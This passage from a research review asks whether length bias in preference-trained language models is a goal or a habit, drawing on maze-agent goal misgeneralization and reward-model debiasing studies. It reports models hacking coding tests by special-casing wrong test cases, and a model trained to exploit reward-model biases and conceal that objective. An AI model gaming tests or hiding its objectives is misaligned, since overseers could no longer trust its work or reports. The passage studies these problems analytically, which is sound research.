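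In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern without reinforcement learning. They trained models to imitate correct answers to multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Without any note, the models answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Telling two of the models to ignore the note made almost no difference.

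They then made the note less reliable in training. On a set of science questions, Qwen3-8B followed the misplaced note 94.6% of the time if it had always been right in training, but only 5.3% of the time if it had been right half the time. On math questions, the rate of following the note reached the midpoint of its rise when the note had been right in about 86% to 94% of training examples.

DPO also taught Qwen3-8B to rely on the note. With β = 0.05, the model ranked the wrong letter first on 81% of the questions when the note was misplaced, compared with 6% when there was no note. These figures measure only the model's immediate preference among the letters, because its written answers broke off before reaching a conclusion.

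A shortcut's influence seems to depend on how well it predicts the reward compared with whatever else the model can learn. The models in these experiments could often do the real task, which gave them a better way to earn the reward. The reward model trained on WebGPT had no good alternative to length, which may explain why it relied on length even though length is a far less reliable guide than the thresholds in these experiments would require.

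### Accuracy can hide a learned shortcut

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with two other training methods on the same kinds of flawed data. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single answers marked good or bad. The researchers put a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the training data, then tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on more varied questions. The table shows how average accuracy changed between the 10% and 90% conditions.

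| Task and pattern in the good answers | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Math: result is always from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

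The largest fall came in the task most like "always choose A", where a model could do well in training by giving the same response every time. Again, larger models did not reliably fall less. With supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0%, further than either smaller model.

DPO looks the most robust in this table, but it may have changed the models less. It made one pass through the data with a low learning rate, while supervised fine-tuning made three passes with a rate almost seven times as high. DPO's accuracy on the document questions stayed near 30% with almost every pattern, as we would expect if training had little effect.

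Steady accuracy also doesn't show that a model ignored the pattern, because a model could learn to put a date in every answer and still answer correctly. Shuieh and colleagues measured only correctness, so their results can't show whether this happened. A test of correctness would also miss length bias, since padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong.

### Correct code, suspicious reasoning

In the experiments above, a shortcut predicted the correct answer in training. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) shows that training on correct answers can produce bad behavior even without such a shortcut. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test case was wrong. An honest solution would fail that test, while a "hack" would add a special case to the code just to pass it.

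The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests at any cost, and it hacked 28% of the time. They discarded every hack, checked the remaining solutions partly by hand, and trained the model on these honest solutions without the instruction. The trained model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction during training, hacking decreased.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest solutions. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. One included a discussion of working around the incorrect tests, followed by a decision to implement the correct logic first. Training on these texts apparently taught the model to reason about hacking in situations where it otherwise wouldn't have. The same data made GPT-4o hack more but reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked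 often to begin with.

Azarbal and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization because the training and test problems came from the same source, so no proxy that matched the goal in training stopped matching it in the test. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* objected that discarding the hacks created a distribution shift, since nobody discarded them in the test. The labels covered only the final code, while the model learned from the whole text, and both descriptions omit this difference. Preference labels have the same limitation, since training also reinforces the preferred response's length, tone and format.

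The experiment doesn't prove that the reasoning was responsible, because the finished code could also carry traces of the original instruction. Training a model on the same solutions without the reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

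## Is a habit of writing long answers a goal?

Even if length bias and the mouse's failure had the same cause, they might be different kinds of behavior. The mouse found its way to the upper right corner even though the walls were different in every maze. A chat model that writes 300 words where 50 would do may only have a default style, much as some people speak slowly without trying to make conversations last longer.

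Blocking the usual route to a result can distinguish a goal from a habit. A system pursuing a goal finds another way to the same result, while a system with a habit does what it usually does and gets a different result.

### Length, lists and tone under the three criteria

Shah and colleagues give three criteria. It is doubtful that verbose models meet the first, good behavior in training, since they may pad their answers there too. They clearly meet the second, which requires them to keep their skills. The third is the hardest to meet, because it requires the model to accomplish a non-trivial task nearly perfectly.

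The goal can't be to write as much as possible, because chat models usually stop after a few hundred words when they could go on for thousands. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models for texts of up to 8,192 words. On the longest requests, which should be the easiest for a system that pursued length, the models often stopped far too early, and some wrongly replied that they couldn't write that much.

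"Write more than necessary" fits better, but it isn't one consistent task either. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as "Paris", and counted the extra characters in 76 models' replies. The typical excess varied about tenfold between models. The kind of extra text also depended on the prompt. Models responded to unclear messages with unrequested content, and when the answer was a one-line command, they surrounded it with explanations and formatting.

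The habit of using lists more clearly fails the third criterion. In the experiments in *From Lists to Emojis*, the trained models used lists in 45% to 57% of their answers. A policy with lists as its goal could easily have put one in every answer.

For tone, the best candidate for a goal is the policy that Leng and colleagues trained on prompts that asked for a confidence score. It rated its confidence 10 out of 10 nearly every time. That is close to perfect performance, but the task is trivial because writing "10" takes no skill.

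However, Shah and colleagues apply their third criterion loosely. In one of their games, an agent earns points for collecting apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields as well as apples after it had destroyed the monsters. Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralized goal as "collect apples and shields". By that standard, a verbose model could have the goal "be helpful at length". Almost any stable behavioral tendency would then count as a goal, so it helps to look at what happens inside the models.

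### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the upper-right corner. The researchers tested the network on 5,239 new mazes in which the cheese lay outside that block and the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

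A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracted the agent when it looked close.

The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Eleven of them track the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%.

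Raising a single number out of 32,768 could also redirect the agent, which then often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for spots far from the route to the upper right, and for some it failed.

The two tendencies did not behave like opposite ends of one scale. The researchers measured the difference that adding cheese to a maze made to the network's activations. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to.

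Even in the standard example of goal misgeneralization, the mouse's behavior was a set of tendencies that depended on the layout of the maze. A language model could therefore still have a goal of writing at length even if it pads only some answers. But the mouse had an internal marker for a place, and moving that marker changed where the mouse went. A language model would need something comparable to have a goal of writing at length.

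### Language models represent length

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, looked for such a marker with *linear probes*, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. In three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes could estimate an answer's length before the model had written any of it. On grade-school math, their average error for Llama-3.1-8B was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. Simple features of the prompt's wording gave about half of that improvement, so the estimate partly reflects which questions need longer answers.

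Merzouk and colleagues varied the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283 by pushing the activations at one layer along the probe's direction. They did not check whether the answers stayed correct, or whether a push in a random direction would have changed the length as much. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scaling a few hidden units gave similar control over length without making the text less informative.

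These interventions show that researchers can use the representation to change length, but not that the model uses it to aim for a particular length. In another test, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" in the middle of a math solution, typically before correcting itself. If the probe is picking up the model's own estimate, length here depends on the work left to do, since a model aiming for a fixed total would not raise its estimate. But the probe may just have learned to respond to the word "Wait".

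### What pretraining supplies

The maze network started with random weights, so it had to learn to recognize walls, cheese and locations during the same training that shaped its goals. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from a huge amount of text by the time preference training begins. That text includes both terse manuals and rambling essays, and the model can imitate either.

The LIMA paper introduced the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skills in this earlier stage, called *pretraining*, and later training (*post-training*, which includes preference training) mostly selects a style for talking to users. If this is right, preference training makes answers longer by giving more weight to features the model already has.

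Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T.

The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. No one can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked.

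Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The best result obtained from a 7-billion-parameter network with random weights was 1.1%.

Training a chat model to be verbose should take far less information than training the maze network to go to the corner. A chat model will usually follow the instruction "Write a long, detailed answer with lists", which is 320 bits as plain text, whereas no instruction could have sent the untrained maze network to the corner.

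Studies of individual words also support the hypothesis. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes evidence that training on example answers mainly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens and leaves the model's representations of meaning largely intact. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that the changes are concentrated near the start of an answer. A small change there can greatly affect the rest of the answer, since one that opens with "Here are seven tips" has to continue with a list.

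### A style that comes with a character

Preference training may strengthen several traits at once. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would write it. Rewarding long, orderly answers might then make the Assistant more like a thorough consultant in its other habits too.

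Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *The Assistant Axis*. They had chat models play 275 roles and found the main directions along which the models' activations differed. One direction separated roles such as consultant and reviewer from roles such as ghost and bard, and the default Assistant was near the consultant end. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions were nearly identical before and after post-training. The two results aren't fully independent, because both versions of Gemma processed the same texts, all written by the post-trained version. But pushing the pretrained version toward the consultant end also made it favor helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches.

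If a model writes long answers because it is playing a character who writes that way, length need not be a goal. The character may still have goals, such as helping the user, and write at length only as a matter of style.

Preference training can also strengthen different styles in different subjects. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, analyze the kind of preference data that taught OLMo-3-7B to give in to objections, with one model writing all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones. If the two models use a feature in shares p and q of their answers, a judge who looks only at that feature can pick the preferred answer with accuracy

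1/2 + |p − q|/2.

Suppose the preferred writer uses headers in 70% of its math answers and 30% of its coding answers, and the other writer does the opposite. If the two subjects are equally common, headers don't predict which answer is preferred across the whole dataset. Within each subject, though, the presence or absence of headers identifies the preferred answer 70% of the time. A policy could learn to add headers in math and avoid them in code, a context-dependent tendency similar to the mouse's.

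### Can training create new tendencies?

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that a little training rarely brings a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute this objection to Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and to Lambert (2025), and some of their own results support it. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best math score they could reach from the pretrained version was 58.4%, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. Some of that gain may come from practice, since post-training included the benchmark's training problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond that the original hypothesis left terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" unclear, so they included a target score in their own definition.

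Training can also spread a habit beyond the tasks where it helps. Mistral's developers added long chains of reasoning to the training examples for the chat versions of their Ministral 3 models (*Ministral 3*, 2026). Scores in science and math rose, but the models also produced excessive reflection, internal monologues and backtracking, which the developers considered unnatural in a chat model. Pretraining may well have included similar text, so the added examples could still have just made an existing behavior more likely.

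Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. On a rival view, the underlying model has its own agency and plays the character for its own reasons. A LessWrong commenter discussing *the persona selection model* raised the related possibility that reinforcement learning will have a stronger effect once developers use more computing power for it than for pretraining. The evidence for reweighting comes mostly from small amounts of training, so it provides little information about that case.

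The reweighting account seems sufficient to explain the length bias. Pretrained models can already write long answers, and preference training only has to make them more common. Similarly, some larger models resisted the option-A shortcut, perhaps partly because they could already solve the problems.

### Do models write less when told to?

If a preference-trained model pursued length above all else, it would resist a word limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tests this directly with 802 general requests. The researchers set each request's limit at the word count of the shortest answer from three leading models, including Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, then told these three and several others to stay within it. The table shows how often each model exceeded the limit and its average answer length, with and without the instruction.

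| Model | Over the limit, not told | Over the limit, told | Words, not told | Words, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% | 277 | 187 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 219 | 183 |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 223 | 158 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 84.2% | 10.2% | 302 | 154 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% | 303 | 145 |

Every model shortened its answers. The two Llama models had the strongest habit of writing long answers but also followed the length limit best, so a strong habit doesn't imply that a model will resist instructions to write less.

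The remaining violations of length limits seem to come more from a lack of skill or training than from a bias toward long answers. Two pretrained Llama models with no chat training exceeded the limit 63% and 72% of the time. After ordinary preference training with DPO, Llama 2 70B still did not shorten its answers when given a limit, averaging 216 words with one and 211 without.

The researchers then added training pairs whose prompts contained a length limit. Where the longer answer had originally won, they set a limit that only the shorter one met and made the shorter one the winner. After this training, Llama 2 70B wrote 220 words without a limit, hardly different from before, and 151 with one. Its violation rate fell from 66% to 7%, and it stayed below 10% even when the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their original size.

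Newer models also mostly keep to upper limits. In Zhang and colleagues' LIFEBench tests, 19 of 26 models scored above 90 out of 100 when told to write at most a given number of words, though some of these limits were very generous. Only three models scored 60 or more when they had to match a length exactly. The researchers suggest that models can't accurately track how many words they have written.

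A model that follows a word limit doesn't have a goal of writing long answers that overrides everything else. It could still have a weaker one, because the limit might switch it from one learned tendency to another, as nearby cheese did for the mouse.

A more informative test would give a model an answer that already contained 200 words of padding and let it continue. A model aiming for a total of about 300 words would add about 100, whereas one that habitually elaborates would write as much as usual. No published experiment seems to have done this. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) uses a program to end answers early, which cut the text of three small models by 47.6% with competitive quality. But because the program controls when the answer ends, the models have no chance to compensate.

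### When extra words cost accuracy

Models also keep writing long answers even when the length seems to make them less accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 standard test questions and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. On those questions, four larger models wrote a median of 197 tokens and were right 40% of the time. When told to be brief, they wrote 78 tokens and were right about 67% of the time. With the same instruction, the accuracy of three small models fell slightly, from 84% to 81%.

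The gain is probably an overestimate. Hakim chose the questions because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change to the prompt might have corrected some answers. A prompt with different wording but no request for brevity would have been a useful control. The benefit also depended on the task. In reading comprehension, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models, perhaps because the questions required combining several sentences.

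Whatever the true size of the effect, the models stopped writing long answers as soon as they were instructed to stop, as we would expect of a default style. The habit lowered their test accuracy, not the reward used to train them, so the result doesn't show that they would give up reward to write longer answers.

Wordiness can also come from uncertainty. Borisov and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks, even when told to be concise. Wordy answers in that study tended to be less accurate and were more common when the model's predictions were less certain. A model that pads its answers because it is uncertain doesn't have length as a goal, even though it doesn't follow the instruction.

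### Pursuing whatever the reward model likes

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a much stronger candidate for a goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about reward-model biases through descriptions and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited described biases that it had never practiced exploiting.

*Diff Mining* (2026) reports that this model's training included 52 invented claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide what it had learned. *Diff Mining* looked for words that this training had made more likely and, for Spanish text, found color words. One of the claims held back for testing was that reward models favor Spanish answers that mention a color.

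The color words alone are weak evidence of a goal, since a model that has read about Spanish answers and colors may associate the two without trying to please anyone. The behavior that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues observed is stronger evidence, because chocolate in recipes and colors in Spanish have nothing in common except that a reward model supposedly likes them. A general tendency to do what reward models favor would extend to a new bias that the model had only read about, while separate habits wouldn't. The model used information about the world to find a new way to reach the same end, much as the mouse took a new route when the walls changed.

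The researchers created this tendency on purpose, so they haven't shown that ordinary preference training produces it. No comparable result exists for verbosity, but researchers could use the same method to get one by training a verbose model on documents stating that reward models now penalize long answers. If the model then wrote shorter answers without being rewarded for them, its goal would be a high reward, and long answers would have been only a means to it.

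## What happens when the reward for length is removed?

If a policy pads its answers because the reward model scores padding highly, training it with a corrected reward should stop the padding. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is already correct, so the remedy is to add training cases that separate the proxy from the goal, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in a random place. We can therefore use which remedy works as evidence about the cause.

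That evidence is less clear in RLHF than in a maze, because correcting the reward also changes what the policy learns from its training cases. The policy writes several answers of different lengths to each prompt. Once the reward stops favoring length, a good short answer scores higher than a padded long one, so longer answers no longer reliably earn more reward. A policy with a misgeneralized goal might then improve too, so it matters how the policy changes as well as whether it improves.

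### Taking length out of the reward model

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with two outputs, or *heads*, one for quality and one for length. They trained the sum of the two scores to predict the preference labels, with extra loss terms that pushed the length head's scores to correlate with length and the quality head's scores not to. The length head could then account for labels that favored long answers. The researchers discarded it and trained the policy on the quality head's scores alone.

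| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all test pairs | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality head only | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanished with little loss of accuracy, but the last two columns show that much of the preference for length remained. The longer answer won 66% of the test pairs, so these accuracies imply that the quality head chose the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The correlation probably pools answers to different prompts, while the accuracies compare answers to the same prompt.

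Eight students compared answers of the same average length (230, 245 or 260 tokens) and preferred those from policies trained with the quality head to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. According to a survey by Lamparth and colleagues, later attempts to reproduce the method were less successful. When Bu and colleagues tried it on WebGPT, the policy wrote 206 tokens instead of 261, but it won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%.

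### Three ways to edit a reward model in 2026

Newer methods can correct a finished reward model without retraining it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for formatting rather than length. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many separate features, to find which features responded to the formatting. They then switched off ten of those features whenever the reward model scored an answer.

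They tested this on RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. On its "Hard" pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, also edited activations during scoring. They found neurons whose activity tracked length, bold text or three other surface features, and replaced each neuron's activation with its median value. They then used the edited reward models to label answers for DPO. With one of these reward models, the edit raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%, but answers were still 19% longer than the starting model's, compared with 20% longer without the edit. A plain length penalty made answers 4% shorter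 than the starting model's and gave a win rate of 46.9%.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed the training data instead. They estimated how giving more weight to each preference pair would affect the reward model's errors on RM-Bench, then calculated weights that should reduce errors on Hard pairs and increase them on Easy pairs, where the right answer has the more elaborate style. About 5.3% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs. After retraining, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy ones. On chat questions the two figures became almost equal, at about 66%, so style had little effect on accuracy there.

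The reweighting also damaged a legitimate preference for answering prompts that sound risky but deserve an answer. On RM-Bench's Easy pairs of this kind, where the wrong response is a refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The full answer in these pairs is both better and longer, so training against length also weakens the preference for answering.

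### Does the policy change with the reward?

Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't show what a policy will learn. For that, Liu and colleagues provide a direct comparison in *BIASREDUCER*. Their method changes only the last step of a reward model, a weighted sum of internal activations. For each surface feature, such as length or confidence, they find a direction C in which activations vary with the feature, then replace the weights w with

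w − λ ((w·C)/(C·C)) C.

Setting λ = 1 removes all of w's component along C. The method corrects the features that most affect the scores on the new data.

The researchers then used GRPO to train two policies, one with the original reward model and the other with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Reward model | Words per answer | Quality | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
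| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 274 | 4.24 | 0.06 |
| | Original | 331 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| | Edited | 285 | 4.53 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 301 | 3.85 | 0.06 |
| | Original | 318 | 4.02 | 0.11 |
| | Edited | 291 | 4.01 | 0.03 |

Editing the reward removed about four fifths of the growth in the length of Qwen's answers and all of it in Llama's, with no clear loss of quality. We would expect this if the reward model caused the growth. The table has no measure of confidence, which changed in an experiment with a simpler correction.

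### A length penalty that made answers worse

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a recent Skywork reward model and the reward

r − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on open-ended trivia questions, for which each model also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

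| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended. But with the strongest penalty, the model got many more trivia questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident, and its confidence predicted less well which answers were right. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused these changes. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

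The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that correcting for one feature moves the policy toward another that the reward model also favors. This reward model had many other biases to exploit. In an independent audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, it favored 10 of 17 suspicious features that a stronger judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials.

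The shift toward confidence could have two causes. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, as Fein and colleagues found, and hedges also make answers longer. With λ = 8, a ten-token hedge adds 0.8 points to the length penalty. The policy might therefore drop hedges just to save tokens, even if the reward model scored hedged and confident answers equally, which would be a simpler explanation than substitution. To separate the two, researchers could repeat the experiment with a reward model that doesn't favor confident wording. Lamparth and colleagues also suggest measuring how strongly the reward depends on stated confidence among answers of the same length, but they haven't yet done so.

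Calling the model "overconfident" also describes only part of the result. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. A shift toward confident wording doesn't explain why the model got more answers wrong. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

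The strongest penalty pushed answers well below the starting model's 192 tokens, so on balance the corrected reward favored brevity instead of just no longer rewarding length. At λ = 4, where length stayed close to its starting value, the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear effect to having only four seeds, but it may also be that serious harm begins only when the penalty overcorrects.

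### Why a fixed set of answers can't show a cure

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such tests can't show whether the correction removed a bias or replaced it with another.

Their definition of a correction starts with the reward model's *reliance* on each feature. This is the feature's coefficient gᵢ in the weighted sum of features that best approximates the reward on the test answers. A *single-axis mitigation* is any change to the reward that brings one feature's coefficient closer to zero on those answers. The standard example subtracts the feature's contribution:

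new reward = old reward − gᵢ × featureᵢ.

On the test answers, the coefficient for the chosen feature becomes exactly zero and the others stay the same. But the policy will write different answers, in which the features may be correlated differently.

In a simplified version of their proof, a reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 1 point per unit of confidence, both measured from the starting model's average. Let β = 1, and let both features follow a bell curve with variance 1 in the starting model's answers. The best policy shifts each feature's average by its own reward, plus the other feature's reward times the correlation between the two features. The table shows the averages before and after removing the reward for length.

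| Correlation in the starting model | Length before → after | Confidence before → after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

All three rows use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so the scores on those answers are also the same. But confidence doubles in the first row, stays the same in the second and falls in the third. If starting models write more when they hedge, the first row is the realistic one, and the reward for length had been lowering confidence.

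Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by what happens to the trained policy.

| Real quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that four starting models with identical test scores can end up with a success, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection, even if the testers know the real quality of every test answer. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are. They also prove that measuring quality and the other features in the policies before and after the correction is enough to tell the outcomes apart, but this is nearly true by definition and covers only the features that someone thought to measure. The categories are strict.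 A change in either direction counts, so even the third row of the example, where confidence falls, involves a substitution.

Post-hoc reward calibration fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues tested this method on five reward models. When they pooled answers to many everyday requests, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to select among answers to the same request, and among 64 such answers the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On math problems, the correction lowered how often one reward model picked a right answer from 71.5% to 67.9%. A different method, which removes a length direction from the reward model's activations, reduced the correlation among answers to the same request for all five models and improved the selected answers for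 four of them.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, real quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests. One is the length-corrected version of DPO by Park and colleagues. With β = 0.05, its win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues considered this drop insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues consider it significant. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't check enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained policy. None of the 30 measured the trained policies' confidence. Successful corrections are therefore unproven, but the survey doesn't show that they are rare.

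### What a lasting attachment to length would look like

The policies in these experiments behaved differently when the reward changed. Qwen3-4B wrote much longer answers with one version of a reward model and only slightly longer ones with another. The Llama policy wrote shorter answers under a length penalty, and its answers became more confident. If the confidence was a substitute for length, the policy switched to another feature that the reward model favored. These results are what we would expect from a policy that learns whatever earns reward, and they show no sign of a fixed goal of writing long answers.

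But these experiments could hardly have detected such an attachment. In both studies, every run began from the original model, so no policy learned to pad under a biased reward before training under a corrected one. The Llama model was already a finished chat model and may have learned to be wordy in Meta's own training. If so, 600 steps were enough to reduce that tendency, but nobody had measured how strong it was.

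A proper test would train one policy with a biased reward until its answers became much longer, then continue training with a corrected reward that slightly favors concise answers. A control policy would start from the original model and train only with the corrected reward. If both policies ended up writing answers of the same length, the first policy's long answers would have depended on the biased reward. If its answers stayed longer than the control's even though shorter ones earned more reward, that would suggest it had learned length as a goal.

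If a policy were slow to shorten its answers, that alone wouldn't be enough to show that it had length as a goal, since a policy that pads every answer produces few concise ones for training to reinforce. It would be better evidence of a goal if the policy started adding extra examples when developers penalized closing summaries.

The option-A shortcut that Mishra and colleagues studied sometimes survived corrective training, especially in other subjects. A habit can therefore outlast the conditions that produced it, at least on kinds of prompts that the new training doesn't cover. A test for length should include such prompts.

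### Changing the maze instead of the reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed goal misgeneralization without changing the reward, by letting a second program choose which levels the agent trained on. In their corner maze, ordinary training prevented misgeneralization only when about 10% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner.

The program looks for levels with high *regret*:

regret = best possible average reward in the level − the agent's average reward.

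An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is somewhere else. The program therefore keeps giving it levels with the cheese outside the corner until it learns to go for the cheese. Choosing levels for low reward wouldn't work as well, because the program could fill the training with mazes where walls block off the cheese. Those levels have no regret, since no agent could do better.

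*Minimax regret* training aims to minimize an agent's worst regret over all possible levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward on any mix of levels. Such an agent can't do well by pursuing the corner, no matter how rarely the original training levels put the cheese elsewhere.

Practical versions of the method only approximate this ideal, but they helped a great deal. In the corner maze, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when just 1% of the original levels had it outside the corner. The strongest version could make small edits to levels and used the best possible reward in each. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to 0.001%. When the edits could also move the cheese out of the corner, the method worked even if every original level had the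 cheese in the corner.

The method's weak point is estimating the best possible reward for a level. Without a program that can solve the level, the method has to use the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates for those levels were too low. One version of the method then did worse than ordinary training.

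If the reward model is biased toward length, this remedy would increase padding. Suppose the reward model gives a concise answer 0.4 and a padded one 0.8. A policy that writes the concise answer has a regret of 0.4, while one that pads has none. The program would select the prompts on which the policy was still concise and train it on them until it padded those answers too.

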